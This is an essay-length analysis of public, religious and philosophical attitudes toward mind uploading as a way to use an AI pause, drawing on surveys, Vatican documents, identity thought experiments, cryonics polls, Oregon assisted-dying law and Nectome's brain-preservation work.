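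Before reading the story, respondents completed a personality test and rated twelve moral dilemmas. In one, they rated how acceptable it would be to smother their own crying baby so that enemy soldiers would not find and kill a group of people in hiding. Finding this acceptable is a utilitarian answer, meaning one that puts the best overall outcome ahead of the harm done to reach it. It is hard to know how the dilemmas affected people's view of the scientist. A man who experiments only on himself might have seemed fairly harmless compared with the killing in the dilemmas.

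The correlations with approval of uploading were as follows, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one:

| Trait | Correlation with approval |
|---|---|
| Sexual disgust | −0.32 |
| Utilitarian answers to the dilemmas | 0.26 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.18 |
| Psychopathy | 0.15 |
| Disgust at germs and dirt | −0.08 |
| Narcissism | −0.01 |

The sexual disgust result is a proper replication. The researchers publicly registered the prediction before collecting the data, and it held up in a sample more than three times the size of any in the 2018 paper. It also held after they accounted for political views, although conservatives were somewhat less approving independently of sexual disgust.

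The paper's title and main finding concern Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate people for one's own ends, which the test measured with statements like "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way". This result is weaker. The researchers had predicted an effect of psychopathy and found one in their original model, but it disappeared when they removed a part of the model that had turned out not to matter. They then replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism and got a better fit. When they included both traits along with narcissism, only Machiavellianism predicted approval. This supports the finding somewhat, but the analysis was still exploratory.

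The correlation is also small, at 0.18. Machiavellianism accounts for about 3% of the variation in approval, so approval of uploading is a very poor guide to whether someone is manipulative. The researchers nevertheless call the association strong and say that antisocial people could adopt uploading disproportionately. Their approval scale did not ask respondents whether they would upload themselves. The nearest question asked how "appealing" the scientist's decision was. A government could also screen its volunteers, in which case the personalities of members of the public who approve of uploading would matter less.

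Opponents of uploading could still use the finding effectively. "Manipulative people like this idea" is easy to remember, and Laakasuo himself told Dolan that utilitarian arguments for uploading may provide cover for a few selfish people who want to live forever. He also described the respondents as "more or less, a random sample of native English speakers", but according to the paper they were not a representative random sample and were probably more curious and open-minded than average.

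### How much approval there is

The best evidence on whether most people approve of uploading comes from *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023), which reanalyzes data from the same 1,007 people. It reports average approval separately for people with different beliefs about the afterlife, and believers approved least. Combining the groups gives an overall average of about 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the midpoint of 4.

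An average near the midpoint could mean that nearly everyone was lukewarm or that the sample was divided. The published margins of error imply that individual scores were fairly spread out, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, about a fifth of respondents scored below 3, which is clear disapproval, and about three in ten scored above 5. This rough estimate suggests a sizeable group of opponents, even in a sample that was probably more open-minded than the public.

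The same analysis found that people who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things approved of uploading slightly less (a correlation of −0.19). The researchers suggest that such people may already expect to leave a legacy and so have less use for digital immortality, but they point out that people can have no need for something without thinking it wrong.

The 2023 paper used the same respondents as the 2021 paper, so it isn't an independent replication. As of October 2026, no other research group appears to have repeated the experiments. The most recent sample dates from about 2019, several years before chatbots made AI a subject of everyday political argument. People who now worry about AI taking over might be more hostile to a mind in a computer, or they might prefer it to an AI takeover.

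### From one scientist to a state programme

The full story used in the 2021 survey differs greatly from the upload proposal. It is set in 2050 and follows Henry Willington, a 42-year-old former neuroscience professor who has been fascinated by the brain since childhood and works alone in his office. He has no government funding, no animals die, and nobody has halted AI development to give him time. The story ends once he is in the computer, so respondents don't learn whether he copies himself, runs faster than other people or takes anyone's job.

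A respondent could easily approve of Henry's decision because it was his own brain. That reason would not apply to a state programme, which would spend other people's money and, if it depended on a pause, restrict what everyone else could do with AI. People who think adults should be free to take risks with their own bodies might strongly support Henry's decision and also strongly oppose a pause.

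The story also presents uploading favourably in some ways. The procedure works perfectly at the first attempt, and the text presents it as fact that all of Henry's thinking has moved to the computer. Laakasuo and colleagues based this version partly on an old online text by Yudkowsky, so respondents read something close to an advocate's description. The people running a real programme would have to ask for public support before anyone knew whether the procedure worked, and their first attempts might fail.

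In another way, the story is unfair to uploading. Henry has not obtained the permits required for human experimentation, because they would take a long time to get and he is confident in his technique. Many readers would consider this reckless whatever they thought of uploading. A state programme would presumably have the permits, so some people who disapproved of Henry might accept it.

Even the most policy-related item on the scale, "The Scientist's action should not be allowed by the law", is hard to interpret because Henry was apparently already breaking the law. The researchers combined the answers with those to eight other items, but a separate figure would not settle much. Respondents who agreed might have wanted to ban uploading, or they might simply have wanted scientists to follow the rules on human experiments. To find out, the researchers could give half of a new sample a version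 in which Henry waits for his permits, and another group a version in which the government recruits him and pays for the computer.

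## Religious belief and religious allies of a pause

Respondents who believed in an afterlife approved of Henry's upload slightly less than others did, but on average they were neutral. Recent Vatican documents are much more negative, because they reject the concept of personhood that uploading depends on. Several religious leaders have joined the campaign to limit AI, and some of their reasons would also count against emulated humans.

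### What believers thought of Henry

The figures come from *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, the 2023 analysis of the 1,007 people who read Henry's story. Respondents chose one of six statements about what happens to the "conscious personality" at death. The researchers merged the four that involved some kind of survival, which left three groups of similar size:

| Belief about the afterlife | People | Average approval (1 to 7) | 95% confidence interval |
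|---|---|---|---|
| There is none | 298 | 4.58 | 4.41 to 4.74 |
| Uncertain | 369 | 4.21 | 4.07 to 4.36 |
| There is one | 340 | 3.91 | 3.75 to 4.06 |

The differences between the groups are statistically significant, but the largest is only 0.67 points. Judging by the published margins of error, afterlife beliefs account for about 3% of the variation in approval, about the same as Machiavellianism. If approval follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen believer would approve more than a randomly chosen denier more than a third of the time.

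The paper concludes that people with less reason to worry about dying, such as believers, are more likely to "morally condemn" uploading. That wording is too strong, because the believers' average is statistically indistinguishable from 4, the midpoint of the scale.

The sample was also unusually secular. About 65% of respondents were atheists or agnostics and only 24% were monotheists, so the study provides little evidence about committed churchgoers, who might disapprove more. This gap matters most for the United States, where the group's 2018 paper linked religiosity to disapproval more firmly than in Finland.

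Because the study merges four kinds of believer, it also can't show whether belief in bodily resurrection makes people more hostile to uploading than other afterlife beliefs do. A Catholic who expects the dead to rise is grouped with someone who expects to be reincarnated and someone who believes that the mind survives but has no idea what happens to it next. Respondents answered the afterlife question after reading about a mind that outlived its body, which may have influenced a few answers.

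People who felt more strongly that their lives mattered also approved less, by 0.18 points for each extra point on the study's seven-point mattering scale. Someone who scored 6 would be expected to rate Henry about 0.7 points lower than someone who scored 2, which is about as large as the gap between believers and deniers. Neither having a sense of purpose nor feeling that one's life made sense predicted approval after accounting for mattering.

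Mattering was associated with lower approval among people who believe in an afterlife (−0.20), people who deny one (−0.18) and people who are uncertain (−0.28), so it isn't simply a proxy for religious belief. The paper describes the relationship as steepest in the uncertain group, but the margins of error overlap so heavily that this difference could easily be chance. The researchers had not preregistered any of these analyses.

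The researchers offer several guesses about why believers approve less. Believers might see the upload as suicide, or as cheating a God who has the right to decide when people die. They might also dislike "playing God", which other psychologists have linked to condemnation of even beneficial technologies. These explanations have different consequences for policy. A scan that left the volunteer alive would remove much of the objection if the problem is suicide, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks people should not make themselves immortal. The researchers suggest testing a version of the story in which nobody can die.

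### The soul, the body and the authority over death

The simplest religious objection is that a brain scan would not capture the soul. If a person has an immaterial soul that departs at death, an emulation could talk and remember exactly like the volunteer while the actual volunteer was elsewhere.

Catholic teaching raises a less familiar objection to uploading. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, denies that the body is an outer shell with the real person inside. Spirit and matter in a human being are "not two natures united, but rather their union forms a single nature". On this view, people who hope to be uploaded rely too much on the idea that a mind can leave its body. Most of them would not expect this criticism, since they usually think the mind depends entirely on the physical brain. But they also think a different physical object could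 continue the same mind, which the Vatican's account seems to rule out.

The note also criticises the Turing test for ignoring most of human experience. The test counts a machine as intelligent if people can't tell its behaviour from a human's. Catholic authorities would therefore probably not be satisfied if an official found that an emulation behaves like the volunteer.

Another of the note's arguments applies less well to uploading. The Vatican contrasts AI with human intelligence, which develops through years of sensation, emotion and relationships. An emulated human would remember those years, which would also have shaped the brain that the software reproduced.

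In *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians that advises the Vatican, addresses transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to overcome human limits, including death. The commission's members approved the text unanimously, and its president, Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, authorised publication after Pope Leo XIV gave his approval. The document describes transhumanism's quest for immortality as an expression of "a presumption that is both naive and arrogant". One passage, which comes close to describing uploading, warns that people may come to regard self-awareness as information to be transferred to digital media more durable than flesh.

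The commission compares such ideas to Gnosticism, a group of ancient religious movements that sought salvation by escaping the material world. Christians also hope to live forever, but the commission expects this to happen through "the resurrection of the flesh", as a gift from God. Uploading would instead offer immortality without the body, through human effort. A Christian who expects the volunteer to rise from the dead might also wonder who the emulation would be once that happened.

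The commission says of God, "Only He can decide who is born and who dies." Destructive scanning clearly conflicts with this, because a technician would end the volunteer's life on a scheduled date. On birth, the commission warns against humanity trying to generate itself by technical means, and against planning genetically perfect offspring instead of having children. Copying an emulated human would be an extreme case of what worries the theologians, because it would produce new people with no parents, pregnancy or childhood.

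This doesn't mean the Church would treat an emulated human as worthless. It opposes in vitro fertilisation but regards the resulting children as fully human, and it could take a similar view here if it became convinced that emulations were persons. It might then find the upload proposal even harder to accept. The International Theological Commission repeats the teaching that nobody may use a human being as "a mere means or instrument" for the benefit of society or the species. That teaching would be hard to reconcile with creating people, and perhaps copying them thousands of times, to solve alignment for everyone else.

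Some of the commission's objections don't require belief in God. It fears a split between a superior, immortal humanity and a primitive one headed for extinction, and asks who would have the power to decide. It also worries that transhumanist dreams divert money and energy from people who are suffering now. Secular voters who fear the concentration of power could find these arguments persuasive.

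### Other traditions

Evangelical Protestants tend to begin with the doctrine that God made human beings in his own image. In 2019, about 65 evangelical leaders endorsed a statement of principles on AI released by the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention (Christianity Today 2019). In its first article, they deny that technology should ever be given human identity, worth, dignity or moral agency. The drafters were presumably thinking of robots and chatbots, but anyone who accepted the article and classed an emulated human as technology would have to deny it all four.

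Islam and traditional Judaism also teach that God will raise the dead and that people may not take their own lives, so many of the Catholic objections have counterparts in both religions. Buddhism differs more, because most schools deny that there is a permanent self for an upload to preserve or lose, and they regard craving for continued existence as a cause of suffering. Yet the Dalai Lama, in published conversations with scientists, declined to rule out that a stream of consciousness might one day enter a computer. This evidence is limited to general doctrines and one remark, and religious authorities could reach quite different conclusions if they had to rule on an actual procedure.

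Some religious people welcome the technology. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006 and independent of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, suggests that God may intend people to bring about immortality and resurrection partly through science. Mormon theology makes this easier to believe than most Christian theology does, because it holds that spirit is a refined kind of matter and that humans can become like God. The Christian Transhumanist Association treats science and technology as a result of humans being created in God's image, a doctrine that other Christians cite as a reason for limits.

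Supporting life-extending technology in general does not commit either group to supporting uploading, and both are tiny compared with the churches around them. But the Helsinki data suggest that some believers outside organised groups of enthusiasts also approve. If believers' scores followed a bell curve, a little under a quarter of them would have rated Henry above 5.

### Religious leaders in the campaign to limit AI

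Religious leaders have mostly entered AI politics over safety, dignity and work. In 2025, two evangelical leaders sent President Trump an open letter warning about AI escaping control and the automation of human labour (Perrigo, *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*). They wanted rapid development of AI tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

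That October, religious leaders were among those who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which FLI organised. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement on the 22nd. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the proposed ban would be lifted only once there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably".

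A day after Bloomberg's report, Christian and Jewish leaders met in Rome and signed a separate declaration that AI must respect human dignity and remain under human control. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* lists among the signatories Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Kristine Torjesen, president of BioLogos, a think tank on faith and science.

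An evangelical op-ed reposted in TaxProf Blog's *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (2026) lists the declaration's five principles as accuracy, transparency, privacy, security and the common good of human dignity. The group met again in Athens in late May and invited leaders of other faiths. The op-ed argues that the market alone won't protect children, truth or human dignity, and that faith communities should help write public policy.

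These leaders could be valuable allies for advocates of a pause. Evangelicals are among Trump's most loyal supporters, and an argument for limits may be better received coming from them than from Bernie Sanders. But signatures from the heads of organisations don't show what their members think. The leaders have also asked for different things. Those who wrote to Trump support faster progress on useful AI, so they might oppose a halt as broad as MIRI's even without any mention of uploading.

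### If the pause were for uploading

How these allies would react to an upload goal can only be inferred from the reasons they have given for supporting a pause. Those who mainly worry about losing control of AI have the least reason to object. An advocate could tell them that emulated humans would have human minds and might find a way to make superintelligence safe. The Statement on Superintelligence would allow emulated humans to do this work, because it doesn't specify who must do the research behind the scientific consensus it requires. But it also requires public buy-in, and religious voters are a large part of the public in many countries.

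Leaders who want limits on AI to protect human dignity would be harder to keep as allies. Many of them object to treating a machine as a person, and to support the upload proposal they would have to accept that a person can run on one. Concern for workers causes a similar problem, because emulated humans could also take their jobs. Pope Leo has said he chose his name partly because AI threatens "human dignity, justice and labour".

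Advocates might keep the coalition together by saying nothing about uploading. Yudkowsky and Soares already invite people who dislike enhancement to support a shutdown and argue about enhancement afterwards. A religious leader could accept that offer in good conscience, since preventing uncontrollable AI is worthwhile whatever researchers do during the pause. But this approach works only while uploading remains one possible use of a pause. If advocates made uploading the official reason, they would be asking religious allies to endorse the idea those allies are most likely to reject.

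The disagreement might become an open conflict over the legal definition of AI. MIRI's draft treaty and the Sanders–Casar bill might both cover emulated humans, so uploading would probably need an exemption. Religious groups that had supported the original law could oppose the exemption without changing their position, and they might already have the votes, contacts and experience to defeat it.

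## Doubts about survival and willingness to be uploaded

People who don't believe in souls can also doubt that an upload would be the person who was scanned. According to the copy objection, it would only be a duplicate, and the person would be dead. In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers, 54% of those who answered a question about uploading called it death. Ordinary people seem less troubled by duplicates when they read stories about someone else. But in two small surveys about people's own futures, only about a quarter to two fifths said they would upload, even if their bodies were dying.

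### One scan, two machines

Suppose technicians scan a volunteer called Maria by a method that destroys her brain. They load the scan onto two identical computers, A and B, and start both at the same moment. Each emulation remembers Maria's childhood and her drive to the clinic that morning, and each insists that she is Maria. The copy objection then goes like this:

1. The emulations on A and B are two different people. An operator could delete one of them, or cause her pain, without the other noticing.
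2. Maria can't be both of them. If she were, they would have to be the same person as each other.
3. Maria can't be just one of them, because they came from the same scan and neither has a better claim.
4. So Maria is neither of them, and since her brain is gone, she is dead.
5. Switching on B did nothing to A. If Maria is not the emulation on A while B is running, she would not have been the emulation on A if the technicians had left B switched off.

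The last step extends the conclusion from a strange case with two machines to any upload made by scanning and copying. The two-machine case would be fairly normal under the upload proposal, since operators would probably want several copies of a good researcher.

Many people find the objection more convincing if the scan leaves Maria alive. In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri recount a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a machine scans his body on Earth without harming it and builds a replica on Mars. He could talk to the replica, but it would feel nothing when he pinched himself, so it seemed clear to him that they were two people. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* (Wiley, 2023) describes a common version of this argument, in which Maria's stream of consciousness stays with her original body and the emulation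 begins a new one. If that is right, it is hard to see how killing Maria during the scan would move her into the computer.

### How defenders of uploading reply

One reply is that Maria is whoever continues her memories, personality and intentions. This psychological theory works well with one machine, but the emulations on A and B continue her psychology equally well, so it seems to make her both. Parfit argued that identity is not what matters in survival. On his view, Maria should care about having successors who are connected to her in the right way, even if neither is strictly her. This may not console a volunteer who signed up because she was afraid of dying and wanted to be there herself.

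The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that a later person is Maria only if that person continues her closely enough and more closely than any rival. *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?* (Brown, 2024), a philosophy thesis, uses this theory to argue that people could survive uploading. If only A is running, Maria could live on as the emulation on A. If both are running, neither emulation continues her more closely than the other, and Nozick thought the most plausible answer was that she no longer exists.

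Critics find it absurd that Maria's life could depend on whether somebody switched on a computer in another room. Woike, Collard and Hood (2020) write in *Putting your money where your self is* that a small difference, such as one continuer coming into existence earlier, might break a tie on Nozick's theory. The technicians could then perhaps save Maria by starting A an hour before B.

Supporters of branching identity say that Maria becomes both emulations, which are each her at the moment of copying and then diverge as they have different experiences. In the Carboncopies foundation's *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*, Wiley, who sits on the foundation's board, calls explaining this theory the bulk of his contribution to the philosophy of uploading. The theory has to explain how two people who can disagree, or owe each other money, are both the same person as Maria. It also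 doesn't make it obvious which of them owns her house or has to keep her promise to work on alignment.

Others would replace Maria's neurons gradually, as the tiny machines did in the Helsinki group's story. According to Brown, the philosopher David Chalmers thinks this method is the most likely to preserve consciousness and identity. There is no obvious moment at which Maria stops existing. A sceptic can answer that a slow replacement and a quick scan might produce exactly the same software, so the speed shouldn't decide whether she survives. The machines could also send what they had learned to two computers, which would bring back the original problem. Gradual replacement is also much further off than slicing and imaging, so a programme trying to shorten an AI pause would be unlikely to wait for it.

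All of these replies assume that the emulation is conscious. Brown treats consciousness as a separate requirement, because survival without any experiences would not be worthwhile.

The upload proposal doesn't depend on Maria surviving. If her emulation can do good alignment research, the research is equally useful whether the emulation is Maria or a new person with her memories. The objection that an emulation is only a copy matters more for recruitment and for how the public sees the scan. A recruiter could not honestly promise volunteers a longer life, but could tell them that they might die and leave a capable successor, and a few altruists might accept.

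### What philosophers and other people believe

About 1,000 philosophers answered the 2020 survey question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. Of these, 54% considered this death, 28% considered it survival, and 18% gave some other answer. The result is an imprecise measure of the profession because only 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey, and most of them could choose whether to see this question.

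Philosophers in the same survey were more evenly split on a teleporter that rebuilds a person from new matter, with 40% calling it death and 35% survival. Many therefore seem to doubt that a person survives being copied even when the copy is flesh, and more doubt it when the copy is in a computer. Some of the extra doubt is probably about consciousness, since only 39% thought that any future AI systems would be conscious.

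Weaver and Turri tested whether ordinary people share Parfit's intuition. They gave 100 Americans a story about Derek, who owns a teleporter. Half read that he wanted to visit his wife on Venus. The rest read that he also wanted to visit his mother on Mars, and that a figure stepped out of a machine on each planet while his house on Earth stood empty.

In the version with one destination, 86% said Derek had hugged his wife. In the version with two, 70% said he had hugged both women, although only 56% ticked both planets when asked where he was. In a second experiment, surgeons put half of his brain into each of two new bodies, and a similar share (73%) accepted two Dereks. In later experiments, people still tended to accept both when the two Dereks lived apart for a week or their bodies changed in different ways.

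Woike and colleagues gave 1,525 people stories about accidents that split one person into two. Participants had to divide compensation money or settle an inheritance, and then say who the original person was. Most relied more on memory, personality and psychology than on the body and social relationships. Many again identified the original with both people. Advocates of uploading could take some comfort from the weight given to memory and personality, which an emulation is supposed to preserve.

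However, Derek arrives on Venus as a living man, and nobody in either set of experiments becomes software. The stories are also about other people, so readers risk nothing by saying that Derek survived. Somebody deciding whether to enter the scanner might want more assurance.

### Who would upload?

*Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang and colleagues, 2024) reports two surveys on whether people would upload if their physical body were dying. In 2020, just over a quarter of 82 people said they would, and almost twice as many said they would not. In 2023–24, 38% of 128 people said they would. Many in both groups were unsure.

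The 128 people answered questions on a website that used video clips to tell the stories of two fictional uploads. Nathan, from the Amazon comedy *Upload*, dies after a car accident and moves to a commercial digital afterlife. Simon, from the video game *Soma*, has his brain scanned in 2015 and wakes up in 2104, after a disaster has left an underwater base as the only habitable place on Earth.

Most participants said they would want to survive as an original, but 28% would also accept surviving as a copy. Participants were much more relaxed about copying when they answered about Derek. The video shown beforehand may partly explain the difference, because in it Simon realises he is a copy left behind and says copies are "not us".

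Most participants were noticeably concerned that an upload would not truly be them, and only a minority saw it as a direct continuation of their previous self. Yet most thought life as an upload would be worth living. Thornton and colleagues conclude that participants were closest to believing in branching identity. The evidence for this is weak, because the most popular description of life as an upload was "a new chapter", which fits almost any theory of identity.

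Just over half of participants wanted to live on in a physical body. Living as an avatar in a virtual world was the least popular option, and a robot body did not appeal to most people. When offered either immortality or a fixed life extension whose length they could decide, 41% chose the extension, over a third chose immortality and just under a quarter wanted neither. Several of those who chose the extension liked being able to decide when they would die.

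Control seems to matter for other brain technology too. In *Most people say they're cool with having chips implanted in their brains*, Vanian (2022) reports that six in ten Americans would consider a brain chip if they could turn it on and off. Someone else would normally control an emulated human's off switch.

### Hopes and fears about life as an upload

Thornton gave participants a list of attractive features of uploading and another of worrying ones. They ranked their top three from each, and she awarded three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. The highest scores were:

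| Hope | Points | Fear | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being there for loved ones after death | 165 | Mental abuse or torture | 95 |
| Increased happiness and well-being | 98 | Life losing its meaning | 71 |
| No physical pain | 81 | Being just a copy or clone | 66 |
| Continuing to learn and develop | 75 | Hacking or lack of privacy | 66 |
| New perspectives and experiences | 62 | Conflict with religious or spiritual beliefs | 64 |
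| Preserving brilliant minds | 59 | Who would own one's mind | 64 |
| No physical limitations | 59 | Conflict with natural laws | 57 |
| Possible survival of humanity | 48 | Unequal access | 49 |

The hopes were more concentrated than the fears. At least 55 of the 128 people must have put loved ones in their top three hopes, since that item scored 165 points. The fears covered so many subjects that no single reassurance would satisfy most people. For example, a law against torturing emulated humans would not reassure someone who thinks endless life is meaningless.

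The upload proposal is a poor fit for the most popular hope, being there for loved ones. An emulated human running 1,000 times faster than normal would wait almost 17 hours for a relative to finish a one-minute story. Operators could slow the emulation down for family visits, but each hour of a visit would then use up about six weeks of potential working time. The two hopes closest to the proposal, preserving brilliant minds and helping humanity survive, scored 107 points together, well below the most popular hope.

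Mistreatment would be a realistic fear in a programme that put emulated humans to work. Whoever controlled the computers could copy a person, change her surroundings or run her in secret, and she might have no way of telling anyone. The participants' worries about mistreatment, hacking and ownership all concern other people having complete power over one's mind, and together they received 225 points.

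### Has uploading become more popular?

Thornton and colleagues' evidence does not establish their claim that favourability towards uploading has "significantly increased" in recent years. They cite a rise in willingness of roughly 12 points but report no significance test for it. With samples this small, the margin of error on that difference is about 13 points, so chance alone could plausibly explain the rise.

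The samples also differed. Thornton's *Mind uploading*, the record for the 2020 data, describes its coverage as mainly British. The later participants came from Prolific, which recruits in many countries, and only 27% of them described themselves as white. The average could have changed because different people answered, even if opinion stayed the same in every country.

The later participants had also spent most of an unusually long session (71 minutes on average) on the stories about Nathan and Simon before saying whether they would upload. Becoming attached to the characters might have made them keener, but Simon's bleak experiences might have put them off. Thornton could not afford a control group that answered without seeing the stories, so nobody can tell which effect was stronger.

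Participants rated the idea before the stories began, and slightly more were favourable than unfavourable. The stories therefore can't explain all of the difference from 2020, when opinion was less positive, but the change of sample could. The best test would be to ask large, representative samples the same short question several years apart.

### Cryonics as a precedent

Mind uploading is hypothetical, but people can already pay for cryopreservation (cryonics). Providers cool the bodies or heads of people who have just died and store them in the hope that future technology can revive them, possibly as emulations. Surveys of this market show how far stated interest can exceed actual sign-ups.

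*BPF's 2015 Attitudes About Brain Preservation Survey*, by the Brain Preservation Foundation, covered 298 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Of these, 29% could imagine signing up for brain preservation or cryonics, and 15% were thinking about it or had already signed up. On average, respondents gave it a 14% chance of working. Expense was the most common main reason for refusing, followed by the lack of proof that the procedure preserves memory and identity, then fear of waking up in a bad condition. Forty-eight percent would let terminally ill patients start the procedure before legal death.

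The foundation promotes brain preservation, and respondents chose to take a survey they knew was about it. So the results are probably more favourable than a representative poll would have produced.

*Comprehensive survey of United States internet users' sentiments towards cryopreservation* (Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra, 2021) polled 1,478 people recruited through the classified advertising site Craigslist in July 2020. Of these respondents, 20% were interested in signing up and 6% said they intended to be cryopreserved. Six percent of all American adults would be about 15 million people, but only about 3,100 living people had made the legal and financial arrangements.

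The sample accounts for some of this gap, since the advertisement mentioned "brain freezing" and respondents were younger and more comfortable with technology than average. But even among those who said they intended to be cryopreserved, 81% had taken no step to formalise it. People who say they would upload might be just as slow to arrange it.

The survey's results on tolerance are more encouraging. Only 4% of respondents wanted cryopreservation to be illegal, although 14% believed most people did. Uploading might meet more opposition because it might be done before death, whereas cryonics providers normally wait until the customer is dead. The most common worry about revival, chosen by 45%, was that loved ones would not be there, which resembles the most popular hope in Thornton's survey.

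People with a strong interest in cryonics can be untroubled by the copy objection. In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43% of respondents said they cared as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves today. An uploading programme might find its first volunteers among such people, but their answers are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

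### Are rich people keener?

*Wealthy Americans will go to the extreme to live longer* (Mikhail, 2023), a Fortune article, describes a survey of more than 3,000 Americans by A/B Consulting and Maveron, a venture capital firm. In households earning more than $250,000 a year, 41% of people said they would download their consciousness into a computer to live forever, compared with 19% in households earning less than $50,000. Futurism cited the article and reported the 41% as a share of "America's wealthiest". That phrase is misleading because $250,000 is a high income, but one that many surgeons and lawyers earn.

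Mikhail doesn't give the exact question or the number of people in the top income group, which would have been a few hundred at most if the sample resembled the population. High earners were also about twice as likely to say they would take other drastic measures, editing their future children's genes (40% versus 20%) or taking potentially risky medications for chronic health problems (42% versus 19%). They may be more open to new medical technology, or more used to being able to afford it.

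The cryonics surveys point in the same direction, but less strongly. In the Brain Preservation Foundation's survey, 37% of people in households earning over $50,000 could imagine signing up, compared with 25% of the rest. The richer group thought the procedures less likely to work, so affordability explains the gap better than optimism does. Gillett and colleagues found a tiny correlation (0.09) between interest and having a high income for one's age.

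### Wanting it and paying for it

Thornton's 38% can't be counted as supporters of a public uploading programme. They were imagining a choice they might make on their deathbed, mostly for themselves and their families, whereas an early programme would upload only a few researchers. The government could win over more of the 38% by promising to upload them too, but it would then have to fund life after death for large numbers of people as well as a research project.

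People can also want a technology for themselves without thinking it would be good for society. In the brain chip survey that Vanian covered, Pew Research Center found that 20% of Americans would want a chip that helped them process information, but only 13% thought widespread use would be a good idea for society, and 56% thought it would be a bad one. Opinion on uploading could easily split the same way, particularly among people who worry that only the rich would get it.

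Conversely, someone who believes an upload is only a copy could refuse to be uploaded but still vote to fund uploading for a few volunteers, because the copies might make AI safe.

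## Destructive brain scanning, assisted dying law and the first volunteers

The people in Thornton's surveys imagined that their bodies were dying, and a real uploading programme would probably start with volunteers who really are dying. A terminally ill adult can already travel to Oregon, end her life legally and leave her body to people who will preserve the brain. However, technicians have to wait until she is dead, when her brain has begun to deteriorate. Almost every country would also forbid a healthy person from volunteering.

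### A volunteer in Oregon

Suppose that Maria, whose brain the technicians scanned in the earlier thought experiment, lives in Arizona, which has no assisted dying law. She has pancreatic cancer, which will probably kill her without damaging her brain. According to *Medical Aid in Dying*, by the campaign group Compassion & Choices, which supports assisted dying laws, only Oregon and Vermont have statutes that do not exclude non-residents, so she flies to Oregon.

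Under Oregon's Death with Dignity Act, two doctors must agree that Maria will probably die within six months and that she is capable of making the decision. She must also ask for the lethal drug twice aloud, normally at least 15 days apart, and once in writing in front of witnesses.

Those requests cover only her death. She would donate her body under the state's anatomical gift law, the same law people use to leave their bodies to medical schools. No statute specifies what she must consent to before someone emulates her, so a private agreement would cover that.

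Nectome, a company that plans to preserve people in Oregon, intends to interview clients about their wishes, according to *Nectome All That I Know*, a customer's account from April 2026. The company would ask a client whether she would accept being uploaded if nobody could revive her biologically, whether she would go early or wait until the technology was well established, and whether she would prefer cremation if war, tyranny or AI made the future look dangerous.

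On the day, Maria mixes the drug and drinks it. She falls asleep within minutes and dies after perhaps 50 minutes, although it can take hours. A nurse pronounces her dead once her heart and breathing have stopped. This is one of two legal definitions of death in the United States. The other is irreversible loss of all brain function, as Scientific American's *Brain Restoration System Explores Hazy Territory between Being Dead or Alive* explains.

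From that moment, nothing done to Maria can legally be homicide, and the federal rules on human research no longer cover her because they protect only living people. Technicians may open her chest, attach tubes to the arteries, flush out the blood and pump in a chemical related to formaldehyde that fixes the proteins in place. They can then store the brain until someone can slice and image it.

Because brains could be stored for decades, a programme could recruit volunteers long before it had a working scanner. But those volunteers would be dying for a project that a later government might cancel.

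No statute deals with running the emulation. Courts would probably at first treat it as software belonging to the computer's owner, and Maria's heirs would keep her house. During an AI pause, the emulation might also be an illegal AI system.

### Nectome and the twelve-minute window

Aurelia Song, who co-founded Nectome, developed her original method on rabbits and pigs. She put the animal under deep anaesthesia and connected pumps that took over from its heart, so the brain was almost never without circulation. She added the fixative first, then an antifreeze for cold storage. The method won two prizes from the Brain Preservation Foundation, in 2016 and 2018, after judges found they could trace the connections between neurons in samples from the preserved brains.

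Nectome wanted to do the same for people. In March 2018, MIT Technology Review reported that the company planned to connect terminally ill clients to the pumps while they were alive and anaesthetised, and believed that California's assisted dying law would allow it. The headline called the service "100 percent fatal". Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, had paid a $10,000 deposit and was 25th on the waiting list, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife*, a reposted essay. A few weeks after the article, the MIT Media Lab publicly cut ties with the company.

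*Nectome All That I Know* blames much of the scandal on poor marketing, since Nectome was only interested in people who were already dying. That is a reasonable defence of Nectome's motives, but the procedure planned in 2018 would have killed clients before their illnesses did, so the headline described the legal problem quite accurately.

Song then spent years developing a version that could start after death. When the heart stops, the cells lining the brain's smallest blood vessels swell and clots form, and soon the fixative can't reach every region. She originally hoped to have two hours to start. In *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund* (Song, 2026), she shows tissue from a 46-year-old man with the nerve disease ALS, who donated his body after an assisted death. Song began the procedure about 90 minutes after he died. She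 calls his the best-preserved whole human brain she has seen, but Ken Hayworth, the neuroscientist who founded the Brain Preservation Foundation, doesn't think anyone could trace its connections.

After experiments on rats, Song set a limit of 12 minutes, with a blood thinner given before death. She has completed the surgery on a pig in four and a half minutes. Future Timeline (2026) reports a limit of about 14 minutes from the company's pig study. A commenter under Song's *Less Dead* (2026), the post that launched the service, objected that the study used only five pigs, that misplaced tubes caused the first two attempts to fail, and that nobody had peer-reviewed the study. The pigs were also young and healthy, and had not died from the drugs that Oregon patients drink.

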